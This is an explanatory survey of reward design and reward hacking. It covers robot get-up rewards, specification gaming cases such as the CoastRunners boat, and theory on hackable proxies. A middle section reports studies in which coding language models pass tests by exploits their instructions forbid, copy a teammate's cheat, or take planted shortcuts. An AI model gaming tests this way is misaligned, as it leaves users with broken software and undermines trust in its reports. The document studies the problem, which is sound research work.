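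The robots are between 0.48 and 0.81 metres tall, so the smallest has to be nearly upright to pass the 0.4-metre threshold, while the tallest can pass it on its knees.

The published reward term for head height is exp(−10(h − 1)²), which peaks at h = 1. If h is in metres, none of the robots can reach that height. The next table gives the sum of the two main terms, assuming the torso is vertical and the head is at the robot's full height.

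| Robot and posture | Head height | Height term | Torso term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, standing | 0.48 m | 0.07 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Tallest, standing | 0.81 m | 0.70 | 1 | 1.70 |
| Tallest, kneeling | 0.41 m | 0.03 | 1 | 1.03 |

The tallest robot, NUGUS, would receive about as much reward for kneeling as the smallest would for standing. Dividing each robot's head height by its standing height would remove the difference.

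NUGUS also failed to learn when it trained alone. With the same reward function, a policy trained on several robots got it to stand up in 81 per cent of attempts. The reward may have encouraged kneeling, but training on other robots was enough to overcome much of the difficulty.

### Paying a robot to fold its legs

*PhoneBot* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-legged robot, 48 centimetres tall, with a smartphone for a torso. The robot costs about 400 dollars without the phone. Its reward for getting up includes two terms for matching the joint angles of its normal standing pose.

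A robot can match those angles while lying on the floor. If the pose terms had large weights, it could get a lot of reward by folding its legs into the right shape and staying on the floor. Hou and colleagues say they kept the weights small for this reason.

The pose terms are weak compared with the main height term, which adds 7.5 per metre. Their weights are 0.02 and 0.0125, so a robot whose joints start an average of one radian (57 degrees) away from the standing pose can gain at most 0.0325 by correcting them, about as much as it would gain by raising its body 4 millimetres. If the first pose term had a weight of 1, folding the legs could add as much reward as raising the body 13 centimetres, nearly half the height of the robot's base when it stands.

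The designers also include a bonus that multiplies the scores for height, uprightness and pose. A good pose adds little to this bonus while the robot is on the floor, because the height score is low, but adds much more near standing height. Hou and colleagues show the physical robot getting up from its front but don't compare different pose weights, so the case for this choice rests on their reasoning.

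### Weights as value judgements

The weights in a reward function determine how much each thing the designer cares about counts relative to the others. In PhoneBot's reward, each collision between parts of the robot's body subtracts 1 from the reward at each step, as much as a loss of 13 centimetres does on the main height term. Taken literally, these weights mean that the designers would accept a robot 13 centimetres lower to avoid its legs touching, though they probably never thought of it that way.

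Weights also have to make learning possible, which can conflict with expressing what the designer wants. HumanUP multiplies the weight of its main torque penalty by 5,000 between its first and second stages. The weight starts low so that the robot can discover how to get up, then rises to produce a motion that the motors can handle. The increase presumably does not mean that He and colleagues cared 5,000 times more about torque in the second stage.

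HoST's weights depend on the surface. Its penalty for bending the knees beyond their normal range has a weight of 0.25 on flat ground and 10 elsewhere. HoST probably uses the larger weight because it produced better training on surfaces such as slopes, not because an overbent knee is 40 times worse there.

Even if the robot learned perfectly, its designer would have to choose between conflicting aims. Huang and colleagues found that getting up more slowly made the motion smoother but used more energy. The same weights wouldn't suit every robot. A footballing robot loses time on the floor, so its designer may prefer speed, while a hospital robot should probably move slowly around patients.

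### Design by trial and error

Designers usually find their weights through the cycle of training, watching and editing that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked the teams behind ten papers on self-driving cars how they had designed their rewards. Eight teams explained their process, and all eight had used trial and error.

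Knox and colleagues warn that a designer can overfit a reward function, so that it works well only under the conditions used to tune it. One such condition is the length of training. Suppose an engineer trains a robot for an hour with each version of a standing reward and chooses the version that produces the calmest stance. The engineer then trains the final policy for a week, and the robot learns that jumping earns more reward, which the one-hour tests were too short to reveal.

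If an engineer adjusts the reward weights until one learning algorithm succeeds, a later comparison with other algorithms will favour that one. HoST's result with a single critic therefore needs some caution.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and others, 2023) also covers this subject, and its subtitle names overfitting and invalid task specifications as the dangers. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites it when saying that trial-and-error reward design is laborious and error-prone even for experts. It also finds that when language models write and revise the reward code, later revisions mostly adjust weights. Adjusting weights can't add a missing measurement, so if a reward function contains only height and torque, no choice of weights will make it depend on whether the robot is standing on its feet.

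Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. A designer may use it to tune shaping rewards, provided these stay separate from the statement of the task, and may change the task reward after learning something about what they want. The foot-spacing factor in *Learning to Get Up* fits the second case, because the researchers saw widely split feet and realised they didn't want them. Increasing the weight on height because one algorithm had failed to learn would fit the first case.

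### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for finding mistakes in a reward function without relying only on trained policies. They developed the checks for driving, but each has a counterpart for the standing robot.

| Check | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A direct reward for sitting up changes the best policy |
| Wrong order of preference | The reward ranks a damaging fall above lying still |
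| Wrong tolerance of risk | The reward favours trying to stand when damage is very likely |
| Learnable loopholes | The robot jumps because height has no upper limit |
| Missing outcomes | No term covers damage to the floor |
| Redundant terms | Head height and base height both reward the same rise |
| Trial-and-error design | The weights suit one algorithm and one length of training |
| Incomplete description | Readers don't know the length of a time step |

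A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, but failing one of the last four is only a warning. For instance, HumanUP rewards both head and base height, and this overlap may do no harm.

The second check needs only two behaviours that people would clearly rank in the same order. The designer calculates the return of each and checks whether the preferred one has the higher return. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Of the nine driving reward functions whose returns they could estimate, seven gave the crash a higher return.

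A flaw found in this way may be trivial. A robot could collect HumanUP's reward for rising by bobbing, so this term scores a trembling robot above a still one, although most people would prefer the still one. But the term gives 1 for any rise, so an invisible tremor earns as much as a large bounce, and the robot has little reason to bounce visibly. HumanUP also drops the term in its second stage.

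### Checking a fall that breaks the robot

The same check reveals a more serious problem in the four-part rule for standing, with its reward of 1 for each standing step. Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps and has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Steps standing | Return |
|---|---|---|
| The robot gets up and stays up | 400 | 400 |
| It lies still throughout | 0 | 0 |
| It gets up, then falls and breaks its camera | 200 | 200 |

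An owner would probably rather have the robot lie still than break its camera, but breaking the camera earns a higher return. The designer can correct this by subtracting 300 for a damaging fall, which lowers the return for breaking the camera to −100.

The third check asks how much risk the corrected reward would accept. If the robot succeeds with probability p and otherwise breaks its camera, trying to stand is worth the same as lying still when

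400p − 100(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 0.2, so the reward favours trying to stand even if nearly four in five attempts break the camera. The reward ranks the three outcomes correctly, but its penalty for breaking the camera is far too small.

Suppose the owner would accept one broken camera in 1,000 attempts. The return for a damaging fall, x, would then have to satisfy

0.999 × 400 + 0.001x = 0

so x is −399,600. The designer would need a penalty of 399,800 instead of 300.

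Knox and colleagues found errors of similar size in the driving rewards. Under even the strictest of the nine, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the team's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable.

With a penalty this large, an untrained robot, which falls constantly, would quickly learn to lie still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with either a reasonably good policy or a small penalty that rises to its true value as the robot improves. HoST and HumanUP tighten their constraints on movement in much the same way. In simulation, the designer can start with a low penalty because the early falls break nothing.

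### How far checking can go

The checks depend on the designer thinking of the right behaviours to compare. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that it is impractical for people to check by hand for every behaviour a driving reward might encourage. Standing is a simpler task than driving, but the robot's body can still take far more postures than anyone could list.

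Designers can extend the search by deliberately programming bad behaviour and calculating its reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* does this for two tasks in HumanoidBench, a set of tests for simulated humanoids. One scripted robot hopped while facing backwards and another rocked in place, yet their rewards were comparable to those of the best trained policies for walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward, and the raters considered all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both co-authors of the paper, but a walking reward is incomplete if a robot can earn it by hopping while facing backwards.

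*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviour matches a person's. The metric can compare many cases at once, but the result can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want. For example, an owner who has never seen the robot fall may rank a fast, violent way of getting up above a slow one, then change their mind when the robot falls and cracks a floor tile.

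## Ways a proxy reward goes wrong

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward but fails the intended goal, such as kneeling on a box when the reward is head height. A high return alone can't identify it, because a robot that stands properly also earns one. Someone has to judge separately whether the robot did what the designer wanted. Each judgement, yes or no, can occur with a high or low return, so there are four possible results.

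| Proxy return | Goal achieved? | Diagnosis | Example under a reward for head height |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Training worked | The robot stands, perhaps after getting up in a way nobody expected |
| High | No | Reward hacking | The robot kneels on a box |
| Low | No | Failure to learn | The robot lies on the floor |
| Low | Yes | The proxy undervalues good behaviour | A robot half the size stands properly |

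In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues use the title phrase to mean much the same as reward hacking, and contrast it with surprises that designers welcome. Their example of a welcome surprise is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts and was pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues place both kinds of surprise on one spectrum and write that they have no objective way to distinguish the two.

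Reward hacking is easy to identify in Go and chess, because winning is both the reward and the goal. It is harder to identify when a robot is learning to stand. Suppose the robot gets up by swinging its legs over its head and landing on its feet. An animator might be delighted, while someone who wants a robot for their kitchen might call the same movement a failure. Nobody can tell from the code and a video alone whether the movement is reward hacking, because that depends on what the designer intended.

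### Wrong weights, wrong quantity, wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty proxies into three kinds. It illustrates them with road traffic, and each kind has a counterpart for the standing robot.

| Kind of fault | Traffic | Standing robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Misweighting:** the proxy includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance | The penalty for acceleration, which increases emissions, is too small | Gymnasium's reward counts effort for almost nothing, so a robot can tremble violently as it stands |
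| **Ontological:** the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same concept | Average speed replaces commuting time | Head height replaces support from the feet, so the robot can kneel on a box |
| **Scope:** the proxy measures the right quantity in too few places or at too few times | The city monitors speed only on highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets | A force plate detects hard impacts only in the middle of the room, so the robot rolls off it before slamming its hands down |

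Distinguishing these kinds of fault is useful because each needs a different repair. A designer can fix a misweighted reward by changing a number, but must add a measurement to fix an ontological fault and extend an existing measurement to fix a fault of scope.

The boundaries are not sharp, however. Pan and colleagues classify a reward that ignores political cost as ontological, although omitting a term has the same effect as giving it zero weight.

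### A brick, a falling creature and a boat

In a 2017 experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the brick over instead of stacking it.

Krakovna and colleagues originally described this reward as depending on the face's height, but later corrected the account. The arm received a fixed shaping reward for grasping the brick whenever the face was above 3 centimetres. This helps explain why the arm didn't place the upturned brick on the blue one, which would have raised the face further without changing the shaping reward.

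The reward function relied on the unstated assumption that the brick would stay the right way up. A bonus for raising a robot's hips above a certain height has a similar weakness, because the robot can push its hips up with its hands still on the floor.

In an older case, from 1994, Karl Sims used evolution instead of reinforcement learning, selecting the simulated creatures that were best at reaching a target. He expected them to walk or crawl, but the process produced tall, rigid creatures that reached the target by falling over. Sims fixed the problem by starting taller creatures farther from the target, which changed the environment but not the measure. The designer of a standing task does something similar by removing boxes and walls from the scene.

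The third case used a reward that somebody else had designed, the score in the racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. According to *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The trained boat instead circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

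A measure that works for people can fail as a reward function. The game's score probably seemed reasonable because most people who play a racing game try to finish the race, but the boat's policy started without that aim, and training rewarded it only for points.

Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 such examples by 2020. Their list shows that reward hacking happens, but not how often it happens or whether better learners do it more.

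### More capable learners, lower true reward

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of capability in four simulated environments: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during the COVID pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane over a river. They wrote a true reward for each task and nine faulty proxies in all. They trained policies on the proxies and measured the true reward those policies earned, which the designer of a real robot can't do because there is no written true reward to measure.

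The main measure of capability was the size of the neural network. Depending on the environment, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward, but for five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
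|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
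| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

One of the four misweighted proxies led to a fall, compared with three of the four ontological ones. The researchers chose the proxies themselves, and nine are too few to show that wrong weights are generally safer.

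In one traffic task, the policy controlled a car trying to join a highway. Small networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Stopping it could raise the average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, each with 3 kilometres to go.

| Behaviour | Highway cars | Ramp car | Average speed | Average journey |
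|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car merges | 27 m/s | 20 m/s | 26.7 m/s | 113 s |
| The car stops for the whole 1,000-second trial | 30 m/s | 0 m/s | 28.6 m/s | At least 143 s |

A stationary car can lower the average speed only by its small share, because its speed can't fall below zero, but its journey time can grow without limit. Average speed and journey time seem interchangeable as measures while every car keeps moving, but they diverge when one stops.

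With Pupper's simplest reward, the height of its body, a small increase in motor strength can suddenly change which behaviour training favours. Suppose Pupper's motors are too weak for the hop described earlier and can raise its body only from 0.15 metres to a peak of 0.20. Hopping then earns about 0.175 per step on average, less than the 0.18 for standing with its legs stretched, so training favours standing. If slightly stronger motors raise the peak to 0.22 metres, hopping earns about 0.185 and becomes the better policy. The robot would then hop constantly instead of standing still, and tests on the weaker version would not have revealed this.

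Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. When they let the traffic policy choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training raised both rewards at first, then lowered the true one. The Riverraid proxy gave smooth movement too little weight, a fault the table lists as harmless.

A strong correlation between the proxy and the true reward did not rule out reward hacking. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some where the true reward fell. Similarly, a designer who checked how well head height correlates with standing only in ordinary postures would learn nothing about kneeling on boxes.

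Greater capability sometimes increased the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded staying alive and penalised shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the score. But some policies exploited a bug that kept the plane stationary at the start of the level.

Some of the falls in true reward depend on a debatable choice of goal. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk more but used more insulin. This counts as a failure because the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money, assuming $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Many patients would presumably prefer the lower risk, and for them the proxy would be closer to the intended goal than the "true" reward.

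Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They tested three versions of this method on five tasks, and each version performed close to chance or worse on at least one task.

### Passing tests in place of working software

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to write software, often rewarding a model when its code passes a set of automatic tests. Each test runs the code on a chosen input and checks the result. The intended goal is software that works, so passing the tests is a proxy. One weakness of this proxy is that the tests cover only some of the inputs users will supply.

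*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how easily code can pass such tests without matching the correct solution. An AI model tried to write faulty fixes for 49 real software problems. An attempt succeeded if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the known correct fix on at least one input. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 per cent of the problems, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8 per cent. Some of the differences may not matter to users, since even with the stronger model only 21.8 per cent of the problems had a difference on an input that the problem description mentioned.

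Rajan also examined 873 attempts from data that developers had used to train an open coding model. The developers had kept each attempt because its code passed the tests. An AI reviewer judged 6.9 per cent of the attempts to be wrong fixes, and other AI reviews gave figures between 6.4 and 10.5 per cent. No person checked these judgements.

Code can also pass every test, with no cheating, and still be unsatisfactory. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some changes didn't solve the problem, and others were badly written. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

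Tests can also reject correct solutions, just as a height reward can undervalue a short robot that is standing. OpenAI notes that tests from real projects can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not to accept every correct solution.

### How often language models exploit the tests

By the definition at the start of this section, an honest mistake that passes the tests is reward hacking, since it earns the reward without achieving the goal. Studies of language models usually use the term more narrowly, for example for passing a test in a way that the instructions forbid. They also usually examine finished models, which receive no reward during the study. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) still uses the term, on the grounds that the models probably learned this behaviour when it earned reward in training.

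A language model also differs from the standing robot and the CoastRunners policy in that it can read a description of the goal. METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, ten times whether one of its plans for exploiting a task matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. But if the training reward depends only on the tests, an exploit that passes them still earns full reward, even if the model would say that the user didn't intend it.

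Researchers have measured the behaviour in several ways:

- Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed tests so that they contradicted the written task, then told models to follow the written task. A model could pass only by breaking that instruction.
- Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave three coding agents programming puzzles and made the tests easy to exploit. Nine of the puzzles had tests that were faulty or rejected some correct answers.
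- Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked seven agents to make predictions from tables of data. A planted shortcut raised the visible score but was useless on new data.
- Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to cheat.

| Study | Task | Could honest work earn the top score? | Rate of hacking |
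|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues | 145 sound puzzles | Yes | 0.7–2.1% |
| Gabor and colleagues | 9 ambiguous puzzles | Often not | 22–44% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Short puzzles with one altered result | No | 2.9% for GPT-5 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Two sets of larger software tasks | No | 54% and 76% for GPT-5 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Data tasks with a shortcut | No | 57.1% across seven agents |
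| Vaid | One faulty test, agent working alone | No | 7% for one OpenAI model |

Cheating rates are lowest where models could earn the top score honestly. Where they couldn't, the rates range from 2.9 to 76 per cent, so the incentive to cheat isn't the only thing that affects how often models do it. The studies used different models and definitions, and none of these figures is an estimate of how often models cheat in ordinary use.

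For one of the agents, Claude Code, the rate of hacking depends heavily on how hacking is defined. Gabor and colleagues found clear hacking in 2.1 per cent of sound puzzles. In another 20.7 per cent, the agent wrote a program that used a rule of thumb to pass some tests without solving the problem in general. They call this misaligned behaviour but not blatant reward hacking, and accept that it might be a reasonable best effort.

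### What reduces it

Clear instructions greatly reduced cheating in some experiments. On one set of puzzles, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 per cent by replacing an instruction to pass all the tests with one to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On larger software tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to hand the problem to a person cut the rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but this option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks.

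Warnings worked less well for Prasad and colleagues. A rule against shortcuts lowered the average rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent, and most of that drop came from one model. One possible reason is that Zhong and colleagues' instruction gave the model an acceptable alternative to passing, while Prasad and colleagues still asked their agents for the highest score.

Small changes in wording can also encourage cheating. When Vaid told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat copied it in 94 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

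Developers can also repair the tests, as a robot's designer might repair a reward function. This is difficult to automate, as Rajan found that 61.9 per cent of the extra tests an AI model wrote rejected the correct fix. Running each new test on the correct fix first catches this error. With that check, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one set of training data.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes how agents passed tests by finding existing solutions instead of writing their own. The developers removed leftover solutions from the training tasks, then searched for remaining exploits and found many that they hadn't seen during training.

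Teaching a model good conduct beforehand may not prevent reward hacking. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers first trained models to follow a written description of good character, but the models still hacked the reward during later reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests.

### Disagreement about the cause

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the model with this training exploited its tasks more often, with a relative increase of between 32 and 170 per cent. They couldn't determine whether training had rewarded similar exploits or taught a general style of reasoning that makes exploits more likely.

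In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) favours the first explanation and argues that models learn the shortcut in training environments that leak the answer. It remains unclear how much loose tests harm the trained model. Rajan himself makes no claim about training, but he cites a controlled experiment in which loose tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.20 percentage points.

Researchers also disagree about whether the problem grows with capability, as it did for many of Pan and colleagues' proxies. Zhong and colleagues generally found more cheating among more capable models, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time. They did find that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as capability rose, but they caution that the hacking may have moved to problems harder than those in their benchmark. Commercial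 models also differ in how their developers trained them, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability the way an experiment on network size can.

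## When maximising a proxy must fail

Experiments show that particular proxies failed for particular learners. Theorists have looked for general conditions under which maximising a proxy must reduce the true reward, and for conditions under which it is safe. Their results rest on very different assumptions, and some of the strongest do not establish how much harm would follow.

### Hackable proxies

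Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *hackable* if some change of policy raises its expected return and lowers the expected true return. In symbols, where Ĵ is the proxy return and J\* the true return, there are two policies π and π′ with

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J\*(π′) < J\*(π)

Suppose a robot spends each episode in one of three postures, and its designer values them as follows.

| Posture | True value | Head height (m) |
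|---|---|---|
| Lying | 0 | 0.2 |
| Kneeling | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Standing | 1 | 1.6 |

Height is hackable even though it ranks the postures in the same order as true value, because a policy can choose between postures at random. A robot that lies down in half its episodes and stands in the other half has an average height of 0.9 metres and an average value of 0.5. If it switches to kneeling every time, its average height rises to 1.0 metres and its average value drops to 0.2. Training could cause this switch, because a robot that tries to stand and falls half the time has about the same average height and value as the robot that alternates evenly between lying and standing.

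Small changes to the numbers would not remove the mismatch between height and true value. A robot that stands in a share q of its episodes and lies down in the rest has an average value of q and an average height of 0.2 + 1.4q. Its value equals that of kneeling at q = 0.2, but its height doesn't reach that of kneeling until q = 0.57. Every mix between these two points has a higher value than kneeling and a lower height. The mismatch disappears only if the proxy gives kneeling exactly 0.48, which would make the proxy a rescaled copy of the true value.

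Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If the robot may use any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable in only two cases: it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on a policy's return being a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it. Two such sums can agree about every pair of policies only if they have the same contour lines.

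The problem remains even if we consider only good policies. A robot that stands in 94 per cent of episodes and lies down in the rest has an average height of 1.516 metres and a value of 0.94. One that stands in 90 per cent and kneels in the rest has a greater average height, 1.54 metres, but a lower value, 0.92. Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem applies to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best return, and to the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

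### Sets of policies that escape

Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that if the robot can choose from only a finite list of policies, such as the deterministic ones, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. If the robot must pick one of the three postures outright, a reward of 1 for standing and 0 for anything else is such a proxy. It scores lying and kneeling equally but never contradicts the designer's ranking.

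*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small omission in this theorem, which fails if the policies all fall on a single line, such as when they differ only in how often the robot stands instead of lying down. Any reward function then ranks the policies from most standing to least, from least to most, or all equally.

Some infinite sets of policies also allow an unhackable proxy. The reward given only for standing is unhackable if the robot must either stand in every episode or choose any mix of lying and kneeling. It becomes hackable if the robot may mix all three postures. Standing in 10 per cent of episodes and lying in the rest then earns more reward than kneeling every time, although the designer values that mix at 0.1 and kneeling at 0.2. Policy gradient methods usually train stochastic policies, so a designer can't rely on the exception for finite lists of policies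 during training.

The designer also has to find the safe proxy. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and its owner values the rooms equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together.

### How much hackability matters

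A hackable proxy can still lead to the right behaviour. The robot with three postures reaches its greatest height by standing, which is what its designer wants. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict and write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

The definition also does not account for the size of the loss. Any mix of the three postures with an average height of at least 1.5 metres has a true value of at least 0.87, so disagreements over how to rank these policies involve only small losses. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could count only losses above some threshold, or weight each loss by how likely it is to arise during training.

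They nevertheless recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deploying it. This is sensible advice for hand-written rewards too.

A simulator can cause the same kind of reversal even when the reward is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models of an environment exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, if a simulated floor has too much grip, a quick way of getting up might look better than a slow one, even though it would make the robot slip on the real floor. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies, unless the two models agree on the ranking of all policies or one of them rates every policy equally. Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that reversals are avoided. The paper also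 derives a limit on how far ahead a planner can look while keeping such errors below a chosen size.

### Attributes that the proxy omits

A proxy may also leave out something that the designer values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this can make maximising it worse than doing nothing. Their model has five premises:

- The designer values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each.
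- The attributes compete for resources. A cost function C rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The proxy rises with the attributes it includes and ignores at least one other.
- The robot keeps raising the proxy until it reaches, or approaches, the highest possible value.

If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

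Suppose a designer cares equally about a robot's height, battery charge and motor condition, each measured in points, and the true utility is their sum. An attribute at x points uses 2ˣ units of a shared resource, so each further point takes twice as many units as the one before. There are 24 units in all, and no attribute can fall below zero points. The proxy is height, which the robot raises by taking units equally from charge and motor condition.

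| Height | Charge and motor condition, each | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 3.32 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 8.0 |
| 4.4 | 0.53 | 5.5 |
| 4.46 | 0 | 4.5 |

At first the gain in height is worth more than the resources it uses. Above 3 points, where the robot might have to jump to get any higher, the loss is greater than the gain, and the final state is worse than the initial one.

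How much utility is lost depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall. If charge and motor condition could fall to −10, the robot would gain only another 0.13 points of height, but the true utility would be −15.4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility falls below any given level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The proof requires that, for every utility level, the set of states that satisfy C ≤ 0 and have at least that utility is *compact*. Roughly, this means that changing a state far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. This tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute adds less value, or takes more resources, than the last.

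A real robot only partly fits these premises. In the model, the robot can hold its head at the maximum height with a flat battery, whereas a real robot would collapse. If the battery can run down during an episode, a reward for height already favours saving charge. Wear fits the model better, because damage accumulates over thousands of episodes and may not lower the return of the episode that caused it.

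### Neth's reply

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth accepts the result about floors but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for showing that the final state is bad.

The compactness condition is too weak in one respect, because it can hold even when maximising the proxy raises utility. Suppose the robot in the example starts with no height and only 1 point each of charge and motor condition. Its utility is 2, and maximising height raises it to 4.5, because charge and motor condition reach their floors before the losses outweigh the gain.

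The condition is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. The worst outcome for a robot may be a flat battery and broken motors, and maximising height could still cause that.

Neth's alternative, Actual Balance, requires that some attribute omitted from the proxy starts above its floor, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. The first row of the table satisfies this because its utility is 7.9, and a robot with an empty battery can reach at most 7.0. Maximising the proxy drives the charge to its floor, so the final state must be worse than the starting state.

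This conclusion follows almost immediately from the condition, so the hard part is judging whether the condition holds in a given case. It does not hold for motor wear, for example, if the owner would rather have a standing robot with worn motors than a new one lying on the floor. Maximising height could then be worthwhile even if it wears out the motors.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The robot could hold the omitted attributes constant, or the designer could keep changing the proxy to include whichever attributes currently matter most. In the example, the designer would stop rewarding height at 3 points, where all three attributes matter equally. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two methods reaches the best possible state under further assumptions about the utility and cost functions.

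Neth objects that these remedies require the designer to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and people use proxies because they can't do this. A more modest approach is to stop maximising the proxy whenever things seem to be getting worse. But the designer may notice too late, especially with something like motor wear, and may not know whether the proxy or something else caused the decline.

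### Why true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for the rise and fall of true reward. The explanation doesn't require the proxy to omit an attribute or the robot to use up a resource.

In a simple example, a robot can lie, stand or jump repeatedly. A policy sets the share of episodes the robot spends on each behaviour, so the possible policies form a triangle with one behaviour at each corner. Lying, standing and jumping have average head heights of 0.2, 1.6 and 1.8 metres, and true values of 0, 1 and 0.3. Training starts in the middle of the triangle and always moves in the direction that increases average head height fastest.

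| Stage | Lying | Standing | Jumping | Height (m) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.20 | 0.43 |
| Path reaches the edge | 0% | 47% | 53% | 1.71 | 0.63 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.80 | 0.30 |

At first the robot replaces lying with both standing and jumping, which raises both height and true value. Once it no longer lies down at all, it can gain height only by replacing standing with jumping, which lowers the true value. The proxy stays the same throughout, but the path changes direction because the robot cannot reduce its lying any further.

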